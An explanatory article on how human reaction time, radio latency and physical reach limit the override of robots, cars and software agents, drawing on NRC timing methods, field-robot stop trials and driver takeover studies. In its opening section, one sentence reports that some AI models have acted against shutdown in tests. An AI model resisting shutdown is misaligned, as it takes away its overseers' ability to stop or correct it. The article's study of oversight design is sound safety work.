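# Time and Physical Reach as Limits on Human Override of Autonomous Systems

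## What a human override needs in order to work

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. A human override is any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes over from such a system while it is running. Examples include a farm worker pressing the stop button on a field robot, a driver grabbing the wheel of a self-steering car, and a trader cancelling the orders of a runaway program. Designers rely on overrides to catch errors they did not foresee, and some laws now require them.

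An override has to take effect before the damage is done, so its value depends on how long a person needs to respond, how far away the control is and how fast the machine works. Some AI models have acted against shutdown in tests, but none of the cases here depends on such resistance.

### The timing condition

Override time runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment the human act takes effect. It has five parts:

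override time = noticing + deciding + reaching the control + transmission + stopping

Time to harm runs from the same first sign to damage that nobody can undo. The override can work only if

override time < time to harm

Noticing starts when the sign appears, even if no one is looking, so it includes any time the operator then spends away from the screen. Deciding includes working out whether the machine is really in error, which can take longer than choosing what to do about it. Reaching the control may mean moving a finger, crossing a field or finding the colleague who has the password. A person has reach if they can get from where they are to a control that works on the system. Without reach, the total time has no upper limit, however quickly the person reacts. Transmission adds latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. Latency affects a remote operator twice, because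 the camera picture arrives late, which delays noticing, and the command then takes time to travel back. Stopping lasts from the arrival of the command until the machine is at rest or the program has ceased to act.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses whether reactor crews have enough time to respond by comparing the time required with the time available. Its 2022 method, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, divides a response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, and adds coordination between teams. The time required includes walking to the equipment, putting on gloves and waiting for authorization. It also includes the time the plant takes to respond after an operator turns a valve. If the task is to cool a reactor below a certain temperature, the time required ends when the reactor reaches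 that temperature, typically long after the crew starts the cooldown. Analysts subtract any delay before the alarm from the time available.

### Why the slow responses matter most

Both times vary from one occasion to the next, so an override meets the condition only with some probability. The NRC method expresses the chance of being too late as

P(late) = P(time required > time available)

In its worked example, the median crew finishes in 20 minutes and 95% of crews finish within 24. The median time available is 30 minutes. If the time available never varies, the crew is late in about 0.013% of cases. If it varies, with a 95th percentile of 35 minutes, the crew is late in between 0.29% and 2.5% of cases, depending on which standard probability curve describes the variation. Variation in the time available can therefore make lateness almost two hundred times as likely, even when both medians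 stay the same.

Those crews are also unusually uniform. According to the NRC staff, most crews' times cluster around the median while a few crews need far longer, and data on control-room actions suggest a 95th percentile about 1.6 times the median. If a crew's median is 20 minutes, its 95th percentile would be roughly 32 minutes, and it would miss a fixed 30-minute deadline about 7% of the time. Times for work outside the control room may vary even more.

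Average override timing hides late overrides, which makes human override look more reliable than it is. If ninety-nine overrides come ten minutes early and one comes a minute late, the average is almost ten minutes early, but the last override still comes too late to work.

Even in nuclear power, estimates of the time required and the time available rest partly on judgment, so a calculated 0.29% is considerably less certain than it looks. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop at which six specialists discussed how to estimate both times.

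AASHTO (1994), the association of American state highway officials, applied the same principle to road design, advising that the assumed reaction time should exceed the average and cover nearly all drivers. The Federal Highway Administration puts normal reaction times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, but the design criteria assume 2.5 seconds, which is above the 90th percentile. These figures are for people who are already driving, not for those who must take back control from automation.

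Bad conditions can also both lengthen the response time and shorten the time available. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) list a reaction time of 1.6 seconds in good visibility and 5 seconds or more in poor visibility. In poor visibility the hazard also comes into view later. At 60 km/h and above on dipped headlights, most drivers are already too close to stop when they first see a dark, unexpected obstacle. A calculation that treats the two times as independent, as the NRC formula does, will tend to give too optimistic a result in such cases.

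### Stopping distance and its software counterpart

For a moving machine it is easier to state the condition as a distance, because braking takes time but also slows the approach to the obstacle. The clearance a machine needs is

d = vT + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is its speed, T the delay before braking begins, a the deceleration and the margin a fixed allowance. Sultan, Sultan and Sadad (2026), in *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling*, work this out for a small inspection rover. At 0.4 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s, braking at 0.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.15 m, the rover covers 0.12 m before it brakes and 0.16 m while braking. With the margin, it needs 0.43 m.

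Raising the speed from 0.4 m/s to 1.0 m/s increases the total to 1.45 m. The braking term grows with the square of speed, so it becomes more than six times as large when speed increases 2.5 times. Halving the delay at 1.0 m/s would save only 0.15 m, whereas slowing to 0.4 m/s would save 1.02 m. Sultan and colleagues conclude that a speed limit can matter more than a small improvement in communication delay. They assumed these inputs for a design study, and the real values would have to come from braking trials.

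The 0.3 s delay includes no time for a person to notice anything. If we add, as an illustration, the 1.6 s that a driver needs to react in good visibility, the slow rover needs 1.07 m to stop instead of 0.43 m, and the fast one needs 3.05 m. At walking pace or below, the human part of the delay can easily add more to the stopping distance than the braking does. The same formula applies to cars. At 100 km/h, with the 2.5 s design reaction time and AASHTO's design braking rate of 3.4 m/s², a car needs about 184 m to stop, and it covers the first 70 m before the brakes act.

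Software has no braking distance, but it does keep working while a person reacts. The corresponding quantity is a count:

actions completed before the stop = action rate × override time

Suppose a user is watching a software agent, an AI model that carries out a task by issuing commands to other software. The user needs 4 seconds to notice a possible error, 5 to decide that it is an error, and 2 to find the stop button. The stop signal takes half a second to reach the agent, which takes another half second to halt. The override time is the sum of these steps, 12 seconds.

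The slowest of the three rates comes from an experiment in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), where an agent operating a computer through its screen took 5.8 seconds to issue one click. The other two are round numbers, ten commands a second for a script and a thousand a second for an automated process. The table also gives the count for an improbably quick user and for one who has left the room for ten minutes.

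| Action rate | Override time 1 second | Override time 12 seconds | Override time 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One click per 5.8 seconds | Fewer than 1 | About 2 | About 103 |
| 10 per second | 10 | 120 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 per second | 1,000 | 12,000 | 600,000 |

An attentive user can keep up with a system at the slowest action rate, but at the fastest, a thousand actions go through even if the override takes only one second. A quicker user or a bigger stop button would not solve this problem. A cap on the action rate would reduce the number of actions that go through before the override takes effect.

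The count of actions measures exposure, which is only loosely related to harm. A single bank transfer may do more damage than twelve thousand page reads. Stopping an agent also may not cancel the requests it has already sent to other systems, which may continue to run for a while.

### Approval, veto and taking over

With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Writers often use "in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) connects it with the ability to intervene in every decision cycle. The narrow sense is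 the useful one for questions of timing, because while the system waits, its proposed action cannot do any harm and a slow answer only causes delay.

That protection weakens when the system asks for approval too often. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. They then approve requests without careful review even though they have time for it.

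Requiring human approval also fails when the delay itself causes harm. If a computer is leaking data to an intruder, a defence program may have to disconnect it before anyone can answer a prompt. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the program may take without waiting for approval. These actions must all be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. All other actions require approval or stay unavailable.

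A veto has to arrive after the machine chooses an action and before the action takes effect. In one run described in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, an agent playing a colour-matching game chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to issue the click. The click would have hit an orange square, but a separate monitoring program discarded it in time, and the agent then chose correctly. Even though this system is considered slow, a human watcher would have had to see the rotation and react in what was left of those 5.8 seconds.

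Taking over a machine's task is also a different job from stopping it, and a person may have ample time to stop it but far too little to take over. Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can pause the car until they have passed, which takes one decision and one command. A driver who wants to keep the wheels off the ground around a tree may have to park the car manually, judging the situation and correcting the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. Whoever takes over needs a full set of controls, a current picture of the surroundings and the skill to do the task.

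An emergency stop is a dedicated control that halts a machine independently of the software running its task. Restarting the machine can be slow and expensive, and Herrmann observes that people therefore tend to avoid the button and let the process run. This hesitation lengthens the deciding stage in the timing model. Herrmann proposes a temporary interruption after which the system resumes by itself, so that a person can act on a suspicion without having to restart it.

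The machine must also have a safe fallback state, which is the condition it enters when someone stops it or it loses contact. For a car, this could be parked at the roadside. Sultan and colleagues note that cutting all power to a robot may let a raised arm fall, so they separate a controlled software stop, which can slow the machine and hold the arm, from a hardware circuit that cuts power to the motors.

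Not every stop needs a person. *The Law of Stop* (2026) treats the human at the stop point as a fragile instrument and argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that halts before it summons anyone. It cites certified flight-control systems that can overrule the pilot.

### How reversible harm buys time

Time to harm ends when the damage can no longer be undone. A designer can therefore lengthen it by keeping actions reversible for longer, without requiring anyone to react faster. If an agent permanently deletes the wrong folder, the damage is done almost at once and no human could intervene in time. If the folder goes to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, the user has 30 days to restore it.

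*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that deleting files, sending email and making purchases always require approval, while reading files and searching the web generally do not. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends building agents that prefer drafts, dry runs and recoverable deletion, alongside previews of the plan and confirmation of risky steps. Each of these preferences lets a person correct an action afterwards instead of having to approve it beforehand, as when a deleted file can be restored from the recycle bin.

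An undo function helps only if somebody finds out in time that they need it. Under the NRC method, an analyst may count on a crew to recover from its own mistake only if four conditions are met. There must be a path back to the failed step, cues that reveal the failure to the crew, at least one member responsible for watching for those cues, and enough time after the cue to make the correction. A recycle bin meets only the first condition. Some actions don't meet even that one, such as sending a message that the recipient has already read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, particularly after consequential and irreversible actions.

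### What makes an override meaningful

A meaningful override gives an attentive, competent person a real chance of changing the outcome. According to Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that person needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and a working control. Without these, they write, approval becomes largely formal. Meeting one requirement does not make up for missing another. A remote operator with a perfect video picture but no brake command can only watch. If a clerk needs a manager's permission to press a stop button, the time spent finding the manager adds to the override time.

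A "real chance" has to cover mistakes as well as lateness. The NRC method combines the two as

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P(error)) × (1 − P(late))

where P(error) is the chance that the person gets it wrong despite having enough time. If a crew is late 7% of the time and errs 5% of the time, the action fails in about 12% of cases. Time pressure enters through the error term: people who hurry may meet the deadline and still do the wrong thing. How small the total must be depends on how bad the harm is.

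The words "attentive, competent" make this a test of the arrangement rather than the individual. If such a person could not have changed the outcome, more discipline from the person on duty would not have helped. *The Law of Stop* warns that oversight rules can leave frontline staff with the blame for events they did not control. It cites Green's study of forty-one oversight policies, which concluded that the policies lend legitimacy to algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

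The definition assumes an attentive overseer, which is open to a serious objection. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. On this view, automation reduces the operator's attention, so a test that assumes attention is too generous. The objection holds for predicting how often overrides will succeed, but the definition still works as a minimum, because if an attentive person could not override a system, a bored one could not either. For arrangements that pass the test, researchers would still need to measure how real people respond after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

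## Stopping a robot in the field

The operator of a field robot usually stands within sight of it and holds an emergency stop. Conditions for a human override are seldom better. Engineers have timed most of the steps in stopping a robot this way, and the operator usually takes much longer than the electronics, which account for very little of the total time. With some robots, stopping is itself dangerous.

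### From the button to a motionless machine

Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, describe a 50 kg tracked rescue robot and its remote emergency stop, which uses about €83 worth of parts. The operator carries a handheld sender with a button that stays down until someone twists it. When the operator presses the button, the sender transmits the change at once over three radio systems: Bluetooth Low Energy, ESP-NOW (a short-range link between small microcontrollers) and LoRa (a slower radio with a longer range). A receiver on the robot passes the signal to a circuit board, whose electronic switches cut power to the motors. The motors can run only while the receiver holds one of the board's pins at a high voltage, so the robot also stops if the receiver loses power. Buttons on the robot's arm are wired to the switches and work even if the board's microcontroller has failed.

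The sender also has a soft stop, which leaves the power on, so the choice of stop determines the state the machine is left in. On the remote-controlled robot in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023), a wireless stop makes the arms hold their position and cuts power to the base so that helpers can push the robot away. A button on the robot disconnects the battery, shutting down the motors, sensors and control computer.

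Some robots have no circuit that disconnects power from all their actuators. The builders of the research car in *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) could not fit one within their limits on size, cost and power, and they say the car therefore lacks a true emergency stop. Its operator can still cut the throttle by radio, take manual control or disable autonomous motion in software.

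A robot that has received a stop command still needs time and distance to brake. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (Hu and Tang, 2020) reports emergency stops of a driverless truck that follows a road-maintenance truck and shields it from rear-end crashes. A technician in the lead truck, at least 30 m ahead, pressed the emergency stop three times at 16 km/h and three times at 24 km/h. The follower took 1.56 to 1.75 seconds and 3.5 to 6.2 m to stop at the lower speed, and 1.78 to 2.13 seconds and 8.1 to 11.3 m at the higher speed.

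One of the slower runs therefore needed nearly 80% more distance than another at the same speed. The average time and distance for the faster runs are also inconsistent with even braking from the moment of the press. The truck would have covered about 6.5 m in that time, but the measured average was 9.6 m. Either the truck rolled on for most of a second before the brakes took hold, or the distances are inaccurate. Hu and Tang consider the times more accurate than the distances, and their formula for the follower assumes that its computer brakes without delay.

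### How far away the operator can stand

A stop button on the robot works only for someone within arm's length. An operator 10 m away who walks at 1.5 m/s needs almost 7 seconds to reach it if the robot is standing still, and never reaches it if the robot is driving away at the same speed. To use the button, people must also approach the machine they are trying to stop. It suits crew members already beside the vehicle, and Hu and Tang's truck can carry buttons on its left, right and front for them.

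With a wired button, the operator can stand as far away as the cable allows. The small self-driving vehicle in *OpenPodcar2* (2026) has a dead man's handle, a trigger that the experimenter must keep holding while sitting in the vehicle or walking some distance from it. Letting go, even by tripping and dropping the trigger, opens a relay that cuts power to the drive motor, and an electromagnetic brake engages whenever the current stops. Radio interference cannot affect the cable, but an experimenter on foot has to keep pace with the vehicle.

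The weakness of fixed wired buttons is that they may be out of reach. In *Wireless Coexistence in Mining*, Sunderman, Coder and colleagues point out that the emergency stop on a mine conveyor may be far from the accident, and that an injured worker may be unable to get to it. With a wireless button worn on the body, the worker doesn't have to walk to the stop. The manufacturer of the one they tested gives its range as 200 m. Athena's cheaper sender has a range of about 20 m with obstacles and more than 70 m without them.

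Such figures are a poor guide to any particular site. Sunderman and colleagues calculated from their laboratory measurements that the mining button's link would hold for around 30 km in empty space with no interference. They offer this only as an illustration, since a tunnel's dimensions can increase or reduce a signal's range compared with the open. An operator has to try a button at the far end of a tunnel to find out whether it works there.

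### When the signal does not arrive

In the summers of 2022 and 2023, researchers drove two robotic trash barrels around public plazas in New York by remote control, while passers-by took them to be autonomous. The drivers had to hold a button to make a robot move, and releasing it stopped the motors. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) reports that this arrangement had failed during early testing. A robot went out of range just before the operator's stop command reached it, so its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received.

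The team's remedy was a watchdog on the motor controller board. A watchdog is a timer that restarts with every message and stops the machine if it runs out. In New York the limit was one second. The sender must therefore keep transmitting a speed command of zero while the robot is standing still. After a watchdog stop, the robot stays locked until a researcher clears the lock.

A watchdog has to run on hardware that keeps working when the rest fails. *NeoRacer* (2026) describes a model racing car for teaching, which can reach 6 m/s. A separate microcontroller halts the car if commands from the main computer stop, whether a program has crashed or the whole operating system has frozen. If the radio link is lost, the firmware puts the throttle in neutral and centres the steering. Neutral does not apply the brakes, so a fast car may roll on for some distance.

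The designer also has to choose how long the robot can go without a signal before it stops. Athena's sender repeats the state of the button 20 times a second over Bluetooth and ESP-NOW, and about 9 times a second over LoRa. If nothing arrives on any of them for 300 ms, the robot cuts its motor power. That allows for about six missed messages on the faster links but fewer than three on LoRa. A shorter limit would stop the robot sooner after a real failure, but also more often for brief gaps in reception. Hu and Tang's truck eases this conflict by using two radio links between the vehicles. If one fails, the truck is designed to warn the driver ahead and continue on the other, but it stops if both fail.

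Sunderman and colleagues at NIOSH and NIST, the U.S. government institutes for workplace safety and measurement standards, tested how Wi-Fi affects a wireless emergency stop. The commercial stop button and its controller communicate by hopping between frequencies in the 2.4 GHz band, which Wi-Fi also uses. The researchers put all the devices in shielded boxes and connected them by cable, weakening the signals step by step to imitate distance. They ran the Wi-Fi link at full load and varied its frequency, bandwidth and power. At each step they watched the controller's safety relay for 30 seconds.

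Every failure in the test was a false trip, in which the link dropped out and the conveyor received a stop command that nobody had given. The button never failed to send a real stop. Lowering the Wi-Fi power reduced the range of conditions that caused false trips. The test did not measure how long a stop signal took, because the researchers could observe only whether the relay was on or off.

Interference thus made this system stop too often. This is safer than failing to stop, but it still causes problems. According to Sunderman and colleagues, a sudden stop can damage the conveyor, and regular false trips make it more likely that someone will bypass the safety system. A bypass would leave the workers without a wireless stop.

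### How much delay the radio adds

Fabian and colleagues measured Athena's link directly. They connected the sender to the power output of the robot's emergency stop board so one device could record both the command and its effect. The sender toggled the stop state a thousand times in each of five settings.

| Setting | Average delay (± standard deviation) | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line of sight, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
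| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a stone building wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Line of sight, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

These are one-way delays from the sender to the power switches, and they do not include braking. The researchers timed how long the power took to come back on after they released the stop, reasoning that a release message takes as long to transmit as a stop message. If they had timed a stop instead, the voltage would have taken time to fade after the cut, and the 300 ms cut-off might have stopped the robot before the message did. The figures are therefore good estimates of the radio delay, but the researchers did not time an actual stop in this test.

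The glass door didn't change the average delay, but the stone wall roughly quadrupled it. Behind the pillar, only 3 m away, one message took 14 times as long as the average. LoRa alone was consistent but slow, and its longest delay came within 32 ms of the cut-off. An operator so far away that only LoRa gets through should expect a delay of about a quarter of a second. The test went no farther than 12 m, so it didn't measure delays at the edge of the range.

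Fabian and colleagues conclude that the radio delay is within the error margin of human reaction time under normal conditions and doubles that time in the worst case. Since the worst-case delay is 268 ms, they must be assuming a reaction time of about a quarter of a second. That is realistic for someone who is waiting for a signal and knows how to respond. Someone who must first notice that a robot is going wrong needs longer, so the radio delay is a smaller share of the total.

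To combine these delays in an example, suppose the operator takes 1.6 seconds to notice the problem and press the button, the time a driver needs to react in good visibility. The robot brakes at 2.8 m/s², the average Hu and Tang calculated for their truck at 16 km/h. The walking speed is 1.5 m/s, Athena's maximum. The running speed is 4.5 m/s, close to the truck's 16 km/h, and assumes a faster robot with Athena's radio.

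| | Walking speed, 1.5 m/s | Running speed, 4.5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator notices and presses (1.6 s) | 2.40 m | 7.20 m |
| Radio in line of sight (8 ms) | 0.01 m | 0.04 m |
| Braking | 0.40 m | 3.62 m |
| **Total** | **2.81 m** | **10.85 m** |
| Total with the longest radio delay (268 ms) | 3.20 m | 12.02 m |
| Total if the signal is lost, 300 ms cut-off | 3.25 m | 12.17 m |
| Total if the signal is lost, 1 s watchdog | 4.30 m | 15.32 m |

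The last two rows assume that the link fails just as the operator presses stop. In the normal case at walking speed, the operator accounts for 85% of the distance and the radio for less than 1%, so a better radio would hardly help. The watchdog's time limit matters more. If it is one second instead of 300 ms, a robot that has lost its signal travels about one metre further at walking speed and about three metres further at running speed.

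An automatic stop can avoid most of the human delay. *Safety* (2025), a test procedure for farm robots from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), requires a robot moving at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s to react within 0.5 seconds of detecting an obstacle and to stay at least 300 mm away from it. At 1 m/s, the robot travels half a metre in that time, but it would travel 1.6 m if a person needed 1.6 seconds to respond. This comparison slightly favours the robot, because the 0.5 seconds starts only after its sensors have detected the obstacle. The robot must also detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials, but the procedure allows as few as five trials, which is too few to demonstrate a 95% detection rate even if all five succeed.

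### Robots that are unsafe to stop

Most industrial machines are safe once their power is off. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if someone cuts its power while it is walking, it falls and may injure the person the stop was meant to protect. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Siemens with a humanoid robot that carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 m work cell. Pressing the emergency stop, or breaking a light beam across the open side, sent the robot a radio command to stop walking and stand still with its power on.

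The team also broke the communication in four ways, three times each. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired network connection and stopped the safety controller. In all twelve trials, a watchdog triggered the stop without anyone having to react, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

Most of that time went into the stopping itself:

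| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Safety input registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

A humanoid cannot always shorten the last stage by stopping harder. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still. An abrupt halt may leave it unable to recover its balance.

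Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed in the standard method for placing a light curtain, covers 1.76 m before the robot has stopped. This is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the person. The 1.1-second figure is based on a radio delay of 39 ms. With the full 192 ms that the watchdog allows, the total rises to almost 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2 m.

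Twelve successful trials are encouraging but don't establish that the stop is safe. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would get through twelve trials without a fall about 7% of the time. The greater difficulty is that the stop relies on the robot's own balancing software, and a walking humanoid cannot yet have an emergency stop that is independent of its software. In a comparable Siemens system for conventional machines, two monitored switches cut the power. Engineers can calculate that this switching stage will fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours, but nobody has such a figure for the balancing software.

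An abrupt stop can be dangerous even for a wheeled vehicle at high speed. On the autonomous racing car in *HALO* (2025), the emergency stop locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, which can make the car lose traction and spin, so the designers keep it as a last resort. For most faults, a separate program sets the target speed to zero and the car slows down gradually. This gentler stop can replace the emergency stop only when the software still works and there is enough road.

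### When people decide to press

Even if a stop button works perfectly, someone has to decide when to press it. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, measured how widely people differ on this. A humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked at 0.4 m/s towards 41 seated volunteers, who clicked a mouse to stop it when it had come as close as they found comfortable. Each volunteer did this eight times, across four arm positions and two room sizes.

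With the arms down, the robot's average final distance from the person was 62 cm in the smaller room and 66 cm in the larger one. With the arms stretched out in front, it was about 98 cm in both. The hands reached 45 cm forward, but people increased the distance by only 31 to 36 cm, so the hands ended up closer to them than the robot's chest had been with its arms down.

The differences between people were at least as large. With the arms stretched out, a fifth of the stops left the robot 1.47 m away or more, about half a metre farther than the average stop. At 0.4 m/s, those volunteers acted about 1.2 seconds earlier than average, although the robot and its path were the same. A designer therefore cannot assume a single pressing time for everyone. The volunteers were judging comfort while nothing went wrong, so the figures do not show how they would respond to danger.

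For *Somatic Safety* (2025), Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues filmed people making this decision in less controlled conditions. Professional dancers, some with disabilities, improvised in close contact with two robot arms. One dancer guided the first arm by hand while the second arm copied its movements for a partner. Each arm had a team member watching it, ready to press an emergency stop if there was trouble.

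In one rehearsal the dancer crouched beneath the second arm, and it swung down and touched their back. The button operator visibly tensed but did not press the button. She later explained that she had been uncomfortable but believed the dancer was taking risks on purpose. The dancer called the improvisation one of their nicest moments with the robot. The operator had enough time and a working button within reach, but she had no way of telling whether the contact was a mistake.

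Later that day she did press. The team had replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it. The film allows a rough timeline:

| Time on film | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 s | The button operator shifts her gaze to follow the arm as it moves lower |
| 20 s | The dancer draws in their arms and glances at her; the software operator makes a concerned noise and stands up |
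| 27 s | The arm changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 s | The arm comes close to the dancer's thigh, and the operator presses the button |

How long the override took depends on which event counts as the first sign of trouble. The operator needed about 2 seconds, counting from the change of direction, or 9 seconds, counting from the moment the dancer drew in their arms. Several people in the room had become uneasy by then without saying so. A laboratory reaction test avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter chooses the signal.

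The operator apologised right after pressing the stop button. She said later that she had worried about spoiling a dancer's performance by stopping the robot, and had not been sure she had pressed the button properly. Practice could remove her doubt about pressing the button, but her worry about spoiling the performance is harder to remove through training. The team disagreed over whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button. A roboticist may recognise a wrong movement by the arm sooner, but a dancer is more likely to know which risks the other dancer has chosen.

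### What operators did in field trials

Reports of long outdoor trials rarely record when an operator pressed the emergency stop, but some record why. For *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran search missions modelled on a contest held by DARPA, the U.S. defence research agency. In twelve of these half-hour missions, teams of three or four robots searched an outdoor course in Brisbane. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot and was to use it if the robot was about to damage itself, a building or an object, or hurt a person.

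The researchers counted five safety events. In one, an observer stopped a robot as it tried to climb a steep ramp, before it could fall. In three others, observers stopped robots that had caught on equipment, pulled on a temporary fence or fallen into a ditch. In the fifth, a robot fell and nobody applied the stop. Even with one trained person for each robot, someone clearly acted before the trouble began in only one of the five events. The researchers did not report how long observers took to press the stop after the first sign of trouble, so it is unclear whether a faster observer would have prevented the others.

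Stopping a robot early also lost mission time, because after a safety event the robot had to stay where it was for the rest of the mission. The one in the ditch lost ten and a half minutes. An observer who stops a robot that would not have fallen loses that time unnecessarily.

Taking control can do more harm than leaving the robot alone. One of the operators told Robinson and colleagues that during an earlier run in a cave, he and a colleague had not trusted the autonomous system and had steered the robots by hand. The robots rolled over, damaging their hardware.

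At the Tsukuba Challenge, an annual trial of autonomous robots on public walkways in Japan, an operator must accompany each robot and stop it immediately if they see a hazard. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports six runs of about 2.8 km by a robot with wheels on its legs. The robot completed all six, taking more than an hour each time. The operator used the emergency stop once, and in another run moved a misplaced road cone that was blocking the way. When the robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's during the final run, no one pressed the emergency stop, and the motors kept straining and heating up until the robot came free.

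The only emergency stop happened when a parked truck blocked the course. To get around it, the robot had to enter the oncoming lane at a spot that approaching drivers could not see, and it could not detect and avoid fast vehicles. The operator knew this beforehand, so they stopped the robot as a precaution and did not need to react quickly. They let it continue once an oncoming vehicle had passed.

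## Drivers asked to take back control

A car with conditional automation, level 3 on the scale from the standards body SAE International, drives itself on certain roads while the person in the driver's seat reads or watches a film, but that person has to take over when the system requests it. At level 2, partial automation, the driver must keep watching the road. The observers who followed the search robots only had to watch and press a button if necessary, while a level 3 driver has to stop what they are doing, work out what is happening on a road they have not been watching, and then drive on it. A stop button would not replace this takeover, because a car that stops on a motorway can itself be a hazard.

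### How researchers time a takeover

In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads, plays a game on a tablet or answers questions while the simulated car drives itself along a motorway. When the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as two crashed vehicles in its lane, a tone or message signals the volunteer to take over. The researchers measure the takeover time, from that signal to the volunteer's first deliberate steering or braking input. The time budget runs from the same signal until the car reaches its limit, which in many of these experiments is the point of collision.

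*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response to a take-over request into stages. The driver perceives the request, processes it, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. Researchers can time some of these steps separately, such as the return of the eyes to the road or of the hands to the wheel. In a separate experiment, Zhang's group found that drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the request, especially when their arms had far to travel.

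Laboratories differ on what counts as a deliberate input. Many require the steering wheel to turn by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal to move by more than 10%. Others stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel or when the driver presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), who reviewed 100 articles for *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, prefer the steering and braking thresholds. They cite experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready barely changed between situations, perhaps because reaching for the controls is largely a reflex.

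### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no need to hurry. The mean of the averages was 2.72 seconds, slightly longer than the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow for people who are already driving to react, which is enough for nearly all of them.

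Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what slows takeovers. These comparisons are their best evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest constant.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
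| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

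*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a device delayed drivers more than four times as much as doing a visual task without one. This fits the finding about arm movements, since someone holding a phone has to put it down before they can steer. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when urgent takeovers are possible, and suggest that a mounted screen could be safer. Showing a takeover request only on a display is a poor choice, because a driver who is looking elsewhere may not see it.

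Zhang and colleagues fitted all 520 averages with a statistical model in which the delays accumulate, because each factor multiplies the takeover time. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover with an audible request, when the driver has been looking at a fixed screen and does not have to consider other road users. The prediction rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding the device, 2.58 if the driver has to consider other road users, and 2.66 if the request has no sound. With all three changes, it is about 4.0 seconds.

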